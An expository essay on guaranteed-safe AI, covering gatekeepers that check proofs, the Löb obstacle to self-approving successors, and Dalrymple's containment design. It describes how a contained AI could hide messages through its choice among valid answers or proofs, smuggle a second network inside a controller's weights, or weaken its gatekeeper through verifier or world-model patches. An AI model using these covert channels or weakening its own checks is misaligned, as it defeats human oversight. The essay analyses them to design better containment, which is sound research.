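# Gated AI Systems That Propose New AI Systems or Changes to Their Own Gatekeeper

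## What a gatekeeper proves, and which outputs make that hard

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs for getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts. An untrusted system, the proposer, suggests something, such as a plan, a DNA sequence or a piece of code. The suggestion is released only if a separate system, the gatekeeper, accepts a proof that it meets a written safety requirement. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They begin their case for it with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

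The design is easiest to understand when the suggestion is something like a timetable. A capable proposer could also suggest a new AI system or a change to the gatekeeper itself. In those cases, it is much less clear what the gatekeeper would have to prove.

### The three components

For example, a proposer might write tomorrow's charging schedule for a 10 MWh battery beside a solar farm. It outputs 96 numbers, each giving the power at which to charge or discharge during one quarter-hour. The gatekeeper has three parts.

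The world model is a mathematical description of how outputs affect the relevant part of the world. For the battery, it might include the fact that 92 to 96 per cent of the energy put in is stored. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require stored energy to stay between 1 and 9 MWh and the cells to stay below 45 °C. The verifier checks a certificate, a machine-checkable proof or bound that uses the model to relate the schedule to the specification.

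Here the certificate could be a chain of intervals. Suppose the battery holds between 2.0 and 2.1 MWh at 10:00 and the schedule charges it at 4 MW. Over the next quarter-hour it receives 1 MWh, of which it stores 0.92 to 0.96 MWh, so by 10:15 it holds between 2.92 and 3.06 MWh. The verifier repeats this arithmetic for all ninety-six quarter-hours and compares each interval with the limits. A similar chain would handle temperature. The check does not depend on how the proposer arrived at the schedule.

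Definition 3.1 of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts this generally. A guaranteed-safe system carries a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a specification and a verifier together produce, under three conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof qualifies, and so does a bound on the probability of failure or, more weakly, an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows.
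- The world model covers "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, erring on the side of including too much.

The third condition looks harmless for a battery. It does most of the damage later.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the typical form of a certified claim: if condition A holds of the system at one time, then the probability that condition B holds at a later time lies within a stated range. A certificate therefore establishes that a particular output meets a particular specification in a particular world model. If the model leaves out a manufacturing defect in a battery cell, the battery can still catch fire even if the proof has no errors.

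The arrangement is attractive because checking a proof is easier than finding one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) builds this difference into its definition of a certificate, which requires the checking procedure to halt on every candidate but lets the search for a good candidate run for ever. A powerful, untrusted AI can therefore do the search. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker, and people need to understand only those lines.

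### Certifying a system and certifying an output

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* repeatedly treats two objects of proof as one. The formal proof, in its simplest form, shows that "the AI system (or its output)" satisfies the specification. The parenthesis hides a large difference. Write M for the set of behaviours that the world model allows, and S(w, y) for the statement that schedule y keeps the battery within its limits under behaviour w. A certificate for one output proves:

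for every w in M, S(w, y).

A certificate for the proposer F, the system that writes the schedules, would have to prove:

for every input x and every w in M, S(w, F(x)).

The second claim covers every forecast, price and sensor reading that F might receive, and F may be a neural network with billions of parameters. The paper's worked examples include both kinds of claim. An AI that translates C code into Rust needs a proof about each translated program, while a household robot needs a proof about the robot itself.

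For schedules, treating the two as one does little harm. If the gatekeeper blocks every schedule that lacks a valid certificate and runs a safe default instead, then the proposer and gatekeeper together satisfy the specification however F works internally. (Each day's schedule must also leave the battery in a state from which the next day can start safely, but the specification can include that requirement.) Dalrymple and colleagues can therefore offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the "core" AI was produced, even if that AI stays uninterpretable. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, makes the same point in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach. He says the complicated system may perform any computation, as long as it produces both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification.

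The argument works because a schedule has no further choices to make. Its ninety-six numbers are all there when the verifier looks at them.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow an approved system to run autonomously either indefinitely or for a finite period, after which it must pass verification again or else shut down or switch to a safe mode. Shorter periods make proofs easier and more believable. They note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that satisfies the specification in the model for n steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand per quarter-hour step, this lower bound is about 99 per cent for a day's operation, but about 3 per cent for a year (35,040 steps) without a fresh check.

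But an approved system's effects can last beyond the finite period in which it is allowed to act. A battery schedule that expires at midnight leaves some charge in the battery, and a system allowed to write software for a week leaves that software behind. The third condition of Definition 3.1 still requires the model to cover what the software does the following month.

The formal definition in the appendix leaves open how to treat such cases. It defines a policy π as a function from past observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that value. A guaranteed-safe system is a bundle ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) falls within some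 permissible set.

The battery schedule fits the definition as a policy that ignores its observations, and a neural controller fits too. But the appendix does not specifically address actions that are themselves AI systems. The set of actions is arbitrary, so it could include "install network N". In that case m must describe what N will do for as long as N runs, and producing that description is most of the problem. The appendix also has no rule for replacing a component. Replacing V with a new verifier yields a different bundle, and the definition does not extend the old guarantee to it.

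### Outputs sorted by what they do after release

Such outputs are not unusual for this approach. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a target range of capability that includes systems able to do autonomous research and improve themselves. A proposer with those abilities could offer the battery's owner at least six kinds of output.

The schedule is an **inert answer**. Its certificate has to cover the consequences of one finished object in every situation the model allows. Even an inert answer can carry a hidden message to the people who read it. If 1,024 different schedules would all pass, the proposer can encode ten bits in its choice among them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The proposer can then only give the one right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where requiring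 uniqueness is too strict, the post suggests capping the information that the choice can contain. Few scheduling problems have a unique answer without an added tie-breaking rule, so I expect the cap to matter more in practice.

The next kind of output is a **fixed trained model**, a neural network that reads the battery's sensors and sets the power itself, with weights that never change after release. The certificate must now cover every action the network would take in every situation it could reach during deployment. This is already a certificate for a system. In his programme document, Dalrymple planned to obtain one by adapting a frontier model into a special-purpose network that is easy to verify and proving a finite-horizon guarantee about it. He would keep a more conservative backup policy ready for when verification fails.

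Advocates describe this part of the ambition inconsistently. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees with the critic Zac Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, and disclaims any attempt at guarantees about such models. The two positions are compatible if the certified network is small and does one job. In *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), which replaced Dalrymple's document, Nora Ammann places hope in neural certificates. Their classic hand-made counterpart is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the system runs and so keeps the system out of unsafe states. An AI does the hard work of finding such an object, and a small trusted checker confirms it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system. Another way to reduce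 what must be proved is to release the network with a runtime gatekeeper, which checks each action before it takes effect.

An **agent that acts and proposes** might run the battery, write its own forecasting code and commission new controllers for neighbouring sites. Its certificate has to cover its own actions and those of whatever it builds. Pérez-Acle describes the difficulty for a program, the simplest such output: the gatekeeper must reason about everything the program might ever do, and a clean record so far does not show what it will do next. If every proposal must return to the original gatekeeper, the agent's certificate need only cover its direct actions and include a proof that it cannot bypass the gatekeeper. If the agent may approve proposals itself, the certificate has to establish that the agent's judgement is reliable.

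The world model is likely to fail here before any problem of logic becomes an obstacle. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach suits domains with solid science, such as electrical grids, and is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open to specify. A general agent works in natural language and across all domains. Hatfield-Dodds objected in the comments that advocates cite closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible and near-future AI when arguing that it is important. The complaint seems fair to me, and it applies most strongly to this kind of output.

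The remaining three outputs alter the gatekeeper. ARIA's programme has long treated some such changes as routine. Dalrymple's document called for "version control" (incremental updates or patches) for world models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he added that AI systems should be able to extend the programme's toolkit themselves.

A **patch to the verifier** could be a faster checker that accepts a new kind of proof step. Its certificate has to show that no proof the new checker will ever accept supports a false claim. Only changes to the part that accepts proofs need such a certificate. Many other improvements, such as a better program for finding proofs, don't need one because the old checker still examines every proof. Ammann's document states that any theorem in the programme's database will be true "modulo the proof checker and its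 axioms", so the guarantee depends on the very checker that this patch changes. If the new checker uses the same logical theory as the old one, Löb's theorem is also an obstacle to a general proof that everything it accepts is true.

The certificate for a **patch to the specification**, such as one that raises the temperature limit from 45 °C to 50 °C, has to address whether the new text still captures what people wanted from the old one. Lowering the limit to 40 °C is simpler in one respect, because a verifier can prove that every schedule meeting the new limit also meets the old one. No such proof exists for raising it, so somebody has to supply facts about battery cells or decide how much risk to accept.

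Last, the proposer might submit a **patch to the world-model pipeline**, the programs and data that produce the gatekeeper's models. Suppose the patch narrows the assumed range of the battery's efficiency from 92–96 per cent to 94–95 per cent, which makes more schedules provable. If the real battery's efficiency sometimes falls to 93 per cent, the proofs about those schedules may be valid but worthless. The certificate has to show that every model the pipeline will produce allows for the battery's actual behaviour. That is partly a claim about a physical object, so checking inside the old model cannot establish it.

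The first of these six, the battery schedule, needs a different kind of proof from the patch to the verifier. The schedule's certificate proves that the limits hold for every way the battery may behave. The new verifier's certificate would have to prove that whenever the new verifier accepts the proof submitted with an output, the limits hold. That claim has to cover every output and proof anyone later submits, and nobody has written those yet. The agent could need either kind of proof, depending on who checks what it proposes. When exactly does a proof about an output become a proof about another reasoner's future approvals?

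## The tiling problem: why a proof-based system cannot simply vouch for its copy

If a system's output acts on proofs, a proof about that output is a proof about another reasoner. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies a simple case in which an agent takes an action only if it has a proof in a fixed theory T that the action is safe. T is a set of axioms and rules of inference, such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) or ZFC (the usual axioms for set theory). One possible action is to build another agent. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats across generations like tiles on a floor.

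In the most straightforward construction, a proof-based agent will not build a copy of itself, even though the copy would have the same axioms and the same checking program.

### What the agent has to prove

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that closely resembles a gatekeeper. The agent takes a fallback action unless its proposer, called the suggester, supplies a proof in T that another action is at least as good. The gatekeeper at the solar farm works the same way, except that the proof must show that the action keeps the battery within its limits, and the fallback is the safe default schedule. Fallenstein and Soares both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this theory comes from.

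Suppose the suggester now offers a different kind of action, which is to install a new system of the same design that will choose the battery's schedules from tomorrow. The new system has a better suggester but checks proofs in the same theory T. To approve it, the agent needs a proof in T that every schedule the new system runs will be safe. The natural argument has four steps:

1. Each day the new system runs either the default schedule or a schedule for which it has checked a proof of safety in T.
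2. The default schedule is safe.
3. If the new system runs any other schedule, T proves that this schedule is safe.
4. Therefore that schedule is safe.

T can prove the first three lines from the new system's code and the world model. The fourth follows from the third only if whatever T proves safe really is safe. If φ is the claim that a given schedule is safe, and □φ means "T proves φ", the missing step is □φ → φ, the reflection principle for φ. The agent needs this step for every schedule the new system might run.

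The engineers who installed the first system used this step too. They believed that T's theorems were true, so they concluded that a system acting only on those theorems would be safe. The agent, however, has to derive that conclusion from T's axioms because it cannot rely on the engineers' belief.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it almost never can. He was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had posed in 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Henkin's question concerned a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself provable. Is there a proof of such a sentence? Löb's answer was yes, and it follows from a more general theorem. Let T be any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check:

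if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T therefore proves the reflection principle only for claims it can already prove. If T cannot prove that a schedule is safe, it also cannot prove the weaker-looking statement "if T proves this schedule safe, then it is safe".

The derivation is short. It relies on three facts about provability. If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because confirming a given proof is a matter of arithmetic. T proves that whenever A → B and A both have proofs, B has one too. And T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated inside T. Gödel's technique for building self-referring sentences also supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → φ". The argument then runs as follows:

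1. T proves L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L. By the facts about provability, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
2. T also proves □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and hence □L.
5. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1". For this φ, the reflection principle is equivalent to T's consistency, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1.

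### The chocolate example

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post by the forum user cousin_it, reduces the agent to a program that answers one of two questions. One question is whether it wants chocolate. The other is whether it accepts another program, whose source code it is given, as its successor. The designer wants a program that takes the chocolate and accepts a wide range of successors, provided that every later program in the chain also takes the chocolate. The chocolate stands for whatever every generation must preserve, such as keeping the battery below 45 °C.

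The post lists three programs that meet the requirement, all of which take the chocolate. The first refuses every successor, which is safe but rules out any improvement. The second accepts only a program with exactly its own source code, so it rejects a copy with one variable renamed. The third accepts any program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner, meaning that the program and all its chains of successors take the chocolate. Only the third works like a gatekeeper, but it refuses itself as a successor.

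*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) explains why a proof-based system cannot simply vouch for its copy. In the post, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. To avoid circularity, the post defines this through finite chains in which each program accepts the next, and requires every program in the chain to take the chocolate. The gatekeeper-like program, B, searches for proofs in T and accepts a program Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. The post then considers what happens when B is offered its own source code.

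1. B accepts itself only if T proves good(B).
2. B takes the chocolate, so good(B) holds exactly when every program that B accepts is good. In symbols, for every program Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).
3. Suppose T proved this. It would then prove the same thing about one particular program R, which refuses chocolate: □good(R) → good(R).
4. By Löb's theorem, T would prove good(R).
5. But R refuses chocolate, and T can prove from R's code that R is not good. T would therefore prove a contradiction.

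If T is consistent, then, it has no proof of good(B), and B turns itself down.

This happens even if nobody offers R to B, because a certificate for B has to establish, among other things, that B would reject R. B accepts R if T proves good(R), and T already proves the opposite, so B rejects R exactly when T is consistent. If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that B would reject R, even though R is plainly bad.

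B is too cautious. If T is sound, every program B accepts is good, so B is good too and has rejected a safe successor. B would accept either of the other two programs on the list, because T can show from their code that their chains keep taking the chocolate. Neither program relies on proofs in T to choose a successor.

Some safe programs have no proof of safety, so a checker that demands proofs will reject them. That loss may be tolerable if the programs are obscure. Here, though, the checker rejects its own design, whose safety was the reason for installing it.

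The same obstacle affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out a second difficulty, which is that the machine must prove that the rewrite is better than keeping its present verifier. If T were inconsistent, the present verifier might accept anything, including a perfect plan. The machine cannot rule this out using T, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is better. Guaranteed-safe AI avoids this second difficulty when the specification sets fixed limits, as it does for the battery, because the proof doesn't have to compare the proposal with the gatekeeper's own future choices.

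### Assuming the missing step

Since T can't prove its own reflection principle, its designers might add the principle as an axiom. Logicians know how to write a theory that includes its own reflection principle for every claim, but by Löb's theorem, such a theory proves every claim, including that R is good.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the harm without formal logic, using what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now or leave the same choice to an identical agent at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. If it trusts that argument, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

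With T = ZFC and no added axiom, the agent cannot complete this argument, so it fails to justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox and warn that a good repair must not bring the paradox back. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically help. They report that a probabilistic system Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle runs into the paradox in almost the same form.

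### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove about itself, but a stronger theory can still prove that a weaker one is sound. The earliest way around this restriction, which Fallenstein and Soares credit to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses this fact. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because T₇ has the axiom "whatever T₆ proves is true". The agent can now make the missing fourth step of the battery argument. All of these theories are consistent if one grants ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an extra assumption about very large infinite sets that logicians commonly use to show that ZFC is consistent.

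But each approval uses up one level. The T₆ agent can approve a T₅ agent, and after seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀, with no lower theory in the series for its successor to use. If the battery's controller replaced itself every night, it would run out of levels in a week.

Starting with a higher-numbered theory only postpones the end. T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand rewrites. A system that starts with a theory above the whole infinite series must still choose a particular Tₙ for its first successor, which then allows only n more rewrites. Ordinals, which extend counting past infinity, can continue the numbering much further, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

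Each successor can also prove less than its parent. A standard example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching tree and new ones grow back according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of each particular height, but not for all heights at once. Peano arithmetic plus its own reflection principle proves it for all heights. A successor that uses only Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove a true and usable fact that its parent could. In a gatekeeper, later versions may block outputs that the first version could have certified.

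Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that works for a restricted class of claims. In the simple version, though, a designer has to fix the number of generations in advance and accept that each will be weaker than the last.

### Why predicting the successor is no way round

The agent could try to avoid trusting the successor's proofs by working out what the successor would do in every situation and proving each of those actions safe directly. This would work for a small enough successor. For example, a battery controller that reads three sensors, each with a hundred possible values, has a million possible combinations of inputs, and a computer can check them all.

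Fallenstein and Soares (2015) are most concerned with successors more intelligent than the system approving them. In *Vingean Reflection*, they argue that the system cannot predict such a successor's actions in detail. If it could, it would already be as smart as the successor, according to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything more intelligent than they are. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor without being able to predict its actions in detail.

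They criticise the standard model of rational choice, in which an agent picks whatever maximises expected utility. One textbook way to compute the best choice is backward induction, which starts with the last decision in every possible history, finds the best action there, and works back step by step to the present. An agent that did this would know from the start everything that all its later versions would do, so it would have nothing to gain from a smarter successor. The model therefore leaves out the problem it is supposed to describe.

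The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in the more realistic situation. They could not have foreseen its moves in every position, or they would have been world-class players themselves. They still knew from its design that it would search for winning moves. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work, expresses this kind of knowledge formally by letting the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers. The agent can prove statements of the form "every action the successor takes has property P" without being able to list the actions.

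The obstacle returns because an agent that can't predict which action the successor will take has to rely on a property that all the successor's actions share. For a successor that acts only on proofs, the obvious shared property is that T proves each action safe. To conclude from this that each action is safe, the agent needs the reflection principle.

The argument from intelligence is weaker for a gatekeeper than for MIRI's agent. The gatekeeper is a small program, but the untrusted proposer that supplies its certificates may be as capable as the successor and could predict the successor's actions for it. Enumeration usually fails here because there are too many situations to check. If the new system bases its schedule on a forecast of 96 quarter-hourly prices, each at one of a hundred levels, there are 10¹⁹² possible forecasts. The certificate therefore has to be a general argument, however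 capable the proposer is.

However, a general argument does not have to rely on the successor's proofs. Suppose the successor passes every command through a limiter that stops charging at 9 MWh and discharging at 1 MWh. T can prove from the limiter's design that the stored energy stays within those limits, even if it can prove nothing useful about how the successor chooses its commands.

Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but they study such agents because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. That reservation matters less for guaranteed-safe AI, where the gatekeeper is meant to release outputs only on the basis of certificates. The same problem can arise even if a certificate only bounds the probability of failure. If the gatekeeper proves its bounds in T, it must show that every bound T proves is correct before it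 can rely on a successor's future bounds.

### When the obstacle applies

The failed approvals above share three conditions:

- The approver reasons inside T, the theory that the successor uses for its own proofs, or inside a weaker one.
- The approver has to conclude that the successor's claims are true, and it is not enough that the successor has proved them.
- The conclusion has to cover proofs that nobody has found yet.

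Removing any one of them lets the approval go through, at least as far as Löb's theorem is concerned.

An approver that reasons in a theory stronger than T can have the reflection principle for T as an axiom. Each approver in the descending chain does this, and people do it informally when they install a gatekeeper because they believe its axioms. They may be wrong, but Löb's theorem does not prevent them from acting on that belief.

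The approver does not need to prove that the programs B accepts are actually good if a weaker condition is enough. T can easily prove that B accepts only programs with a proof of goodness, and *Working through a small tiling result* repairs the problem by redefining "good" so that this kind of fact is sufficient. The approver also does not need to trust proofs when it has other grounds for believing that the successor is safe, as with the limiter.

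The condition about future proofs is the easiest to overlook. When the approver already has a proof of φ, it can check the proof and repeat its steps to derive φ, without having to infer φ from "φ has a proof". T can even prove, for any fixed limit on proof length, that if φ has a proof within that limit then φ is true. The obvious method is to examine every candidate proof, which is impractical because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of a thousand symbols. Löb's theorem applies when proof length has no limit, as with the proofs that B might accept.

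The battery's daily schedule avoids the problem because its certificate is finished before the gatekeeper has to decide. The agent that commissions controllers for neighbouring sites also avoids it, as long as each controller must come back to the original gatekeeper. All three conditions hold if the agent may instead approve the controllers itself, using proofs in T that it will check next month, and the gatekeeper must certify today in T that those controllers will be safe because they will have been proved safe in T.

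## The case for never letting the system propose general AI or changes to its gatekeeper

The simplest way to avoid that case is to have the gatekeeper refuse any output that is a general AI system or a change to the gatekeeper, and accept only systems that build nothing further, such as battery controllers. Dalrymple argued for much of this restriction in *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, a podcast episode that the Future of Life Institute published on 9 January 2025. He wants a contained, very capable AI to do research by itself on special-purpose agents, "but not on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and he excludes self-improvement.

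He argues that an AI able to improve itself should also be able to design special-purpose agents for a great many purposes. His examples include a policy for charging batteries according to forecasts of sunshine and demand, new battery materials, faster clinical trials and cheaper monoclonal antibodies. He puts the cost of balancing the electrical grid at about £3 billion a year, up from about half a billion ten years earlier, so even one narrow agent could be worth a lot.

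The restriction also removes the difficulty with Löb's theorem, because a controller that only sets charging power doesn't approve successors. And if the verifier never changes, nobody has to prove a new one sound.

This restriction also makes the specification easier to write. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already build safety arguments for machines with a well-defined use. Dalrymple thinks doing the same for open-ended use is very hard. He would rather use AI to make the existing practice fast enough to repeat across many narrow uses.

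### Why the approach belongs to a middle phase

Dalrymple divides the growth of AI capability into three phases. In the present phase, the main danger is misuse, and developers can respond with monitoring and defences against users who try to get round safeguards. In the last phase, an AI might discover new science that defeats its containment before anyone notices, so safety requires an AI that behaves well in any situation. He assigns agent foundations, the field that includes the work on tiling, to this last phase.

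Between the two is a period in which an AI is too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to talk to, because it might write unstoppable malware or be extremely persuasive. A determined effort could still contain it. Dalrymple's median guess is that this period would last six or seven years. He roughly assumes that effective computing power grows tenfold each year and that the period spans six or seven tenfold increases, and he stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

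This is another reason to ban self-improvement. An AI that redesigns itself could enter the last phase while still inside a box that is only strong enough for the middle phase.

The plan is a stopgap, as Dalrymple acknowledged in an earlier draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he wrote as davidad. He accepted that the plan might "route around the central problem" if that problem is to build a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He would have preferred AIs that people could trust as moral agents, but feared nobody would know how to build them before AGI arrived.

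### How the containment works

The outermost layer is a computer whose hardware and operating system are both formally verified. The proofs about the processor start from the physics of semiconductors. The proofs about the operating system assume that the processor meets its specification, and show that no information leaks out (confidentiality) or in (integrity), whatever program runs. Information could still leak through a physical effect that the model of semiconductor physics omits.

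Part of this layer exists. Dalrymple says that seL4, a small verified operating-system kernel, has had no exploitable bugs for ten years. Ammann adds that it withstood sustained attacks by testers while running on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But in January 2025 Dalrymple was still calling for drivers that would let seL4 run NVIDIA's AI chips, and that work lay outside his programme.

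Inside the box, a request goes through four steps:

1. People supply a formal problem with exactly one best solution.
2. The AI finds the solution and a proof that it is both correct and unique.
3. A checker inside the box verifies the proof. For extra security, the box could send encrypted copies to five other computer clusters, each with a different checker.
4. The box releases the solution and keeps or destroys the proof.

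Machines check the proof, which stays inside, and people audit only the theorem. This is because a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an AI could hide a message in its choice among them, for example in the order of the steps.

Dalrymple expects an AI this capable to be right most of the time anyway. He cares more about giving people grounds for confidence in its answers and leaving it little power to steer events through what it writes.

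Requiring a unique answer limits how much information the AI can choose to send, however long the answer is. A schedule of 96 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 1,536 bits, but if the question determines every number, the AI chooses only whether to answer. With N acceptable answers, it could send up to log₂(N + 1) bits by choosing one of them or not answering.

An AI can send information through its choice of which questions to answer and which to decline. Over a thousand questions, those choices can carry up to a thousand bits. The timing of the answers could carry more, unless the box always releases them at a fixed time. The AI must also have no part in writing the questions, or it could choose one whose only answer contains its message. Dalrymple has people write the questions, with help from weaker AI systems that are safe to talk to.

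### Model weights are not a unique solution

The rule works better for a schedule than for a neural network. A network with a billion eight-bit parameters takes up one gigabyte, and many different parameter settings would make an acceptable battery controller.

Suppose one hidden layer of the controller has a thousand interchangeable units. Reordering them, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. There are 1000! possible orders, so the AI's choice of order can carry about 8,500 bits, or more than a thousand characters of text. A fixed rule for ordering the units would remove this channel, but others would remain. For example, if the controller has a billion weights and the last bit of each makes no important difference to it, the AI can choose those billion bits freely.

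Eight billion bits is an upper limit on what could be hidden, since the controller needs some of them to work. Still, half of that space could hold a second network with a billion parameters at four bits each. The hidden network would do nothing until someone or something extracted it, but a ban on general successors is much weaker if one can leave the box inside an approved controller.

This affects Dalrymple's own default design, in which the box releases a black-box neural network, a smaller backup controller and a runtime gatekeeper. If the network is an adapted frontier model, as his programme document proposed, its weights derive from an untrusted model's weights.

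He does allow outputs that are only close to unique, with a numerical bound on how much information leaves. Such a bound could work for a small controller, since ten thousand 8-bit parameters hold at most 80,000 bits, or about ten kilobytes. A system with a billion parameters would need a much tighter bound than the number of bits in its file.

One possible repair is to release a short training recipe instead of the weights. People outside would run the recipe with fixed data and fixed random numbers, so it could produce only one network. The AI inside could run the same recipe and prove that the resulting network is safe. If the recipe is 300 bits long, the AI has chosen at most 300 bits. Training would have to be exactly reproducible, and the designers would give up whatever the AI could have gained by setting the weights directly. Otherwise, the designers have to accept the hidden information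 and rely on a proof that holds for any network.

### Where "special-purpose" ends

A system built for a narrow task may still have general capabilities. A commenter on Dalrymple's earlier draft described using the plan to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate. The commenter wrote that the resulting policy would be "probably an AGI with high capabilities", with a proof that it would only complete the task and shut down. If the world model were wrong, that policy could do far more damage than a simple machine with the same job.

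Dalrymple would let narrow agents act autonomously, but not general ones. An agent that makes antibodies would be allowed, as long as it does nothing else. A verifier needs something more definite to check than that condition, such as a fixed interface. The battery controller could output one power level every quarter-hour, have no means of running new code, and stop after a year. The verifier could check those limits without knowing what else the network might be able to do.

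Software is harder to restrict this way. Dalrymple includes verified software and hardware among the agents' products, and Ammann's document lists compilers and operating-system kernels as possible applications. Although a compiler has one narrow job, replacing the one that compiles the gatekeeper's own code changes the gatekeeper. The ban therefore has to depend on where an output will run as well as what it does.

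The earlier draft would have failed such a test. Its top-level policy would have run for perhaps decades, setting goals for short-lived policies and delegating tasks to them. Dalrymple now describes that draft as largely outdated.

### What happens if rivals don't accept the restriction

The restriction has a large economic cost. Dalrymple says it rules out "drop-in remote workers", and that only a minority of valuable work can be defined precisely enough for the system to do it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he estimates that share at about 15 per cent of the economy. He claims that if the programme succeeds, this would be enough, at ordinary discount rates, to make it rational for everyone to delay full superintelligence for about 12 years.

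The claim comes from a simple model in the appendix to his programme document. Two players each choose restricted or unrestricted AI. A restricted player receives a fraction α₀ of the value of unrestricted AI for T years, and all of it afterwards. If a pound next year is worth γ pounds today, the player keeps this fraction of the total:

α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ).

With a discount rate of 5.33 per cent, a ten-year wait and α₀ at 16.9 per cent, α is about 66 per cent. If the restricted systems provided nothing during those ten years, α would still be 59 per cent. The claim therefore depends much more on the length of the wait than on how much of the economy the restricted systems can serve.

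Whether a player gains by breaking an agreement also depends on how dangerous unrestricted AI is. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that an accident would destroy all the value and ignores accidents under restriction. The appendix defends 50 per cent as the least confident estimate of the chance of an accident. At that risk, a player who breaks the agreement and wins the race expects 50 per cent of the value, less than the 66 per cent from keeping to it. If the chance of an accident is only 10 per cent, the same player expects 90 per cent. Breaking the agreement and winning becomes better than keeping to it when the risk falls below about one in three.

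Even at 50 per cent, restriction is a poor choice for a player whose rival has already rejected it. Under the model's assumptions, the restricted player will almost certainly lose the race. Joining the race doesn't make an accident less likely, but it gives that player an even chance of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for everyone, provided each player expects the others to cooperate.

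Dalrymple accepts this condition. He thinks the heads of the leading AI companies share an understanding of the stakes, but many other decision-makers, including those in governments, do not. To help rivals trust one another, he proposes AI chips that enforce agreed rules on the computations they run. A quorum of stakeholders could update the rules, within limits set by further rules. He considers it an open question whether such chips could detect tampering by a state.

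### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million programme originally aimed to make such an agreement more likely. The goal in Dalrymple's document was a scientific consensus that restricted systems could make the world safe for unrestricted AI within 15 years, while producing more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's potential value.

In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that he had stopped the selection of a team for the programme's machine-learning strand. He had come to expect ordinary AI development to soon supply many of the capabilities the team was to build, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA's funding page now lists the strand as cancelled. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in areas such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as programme director.

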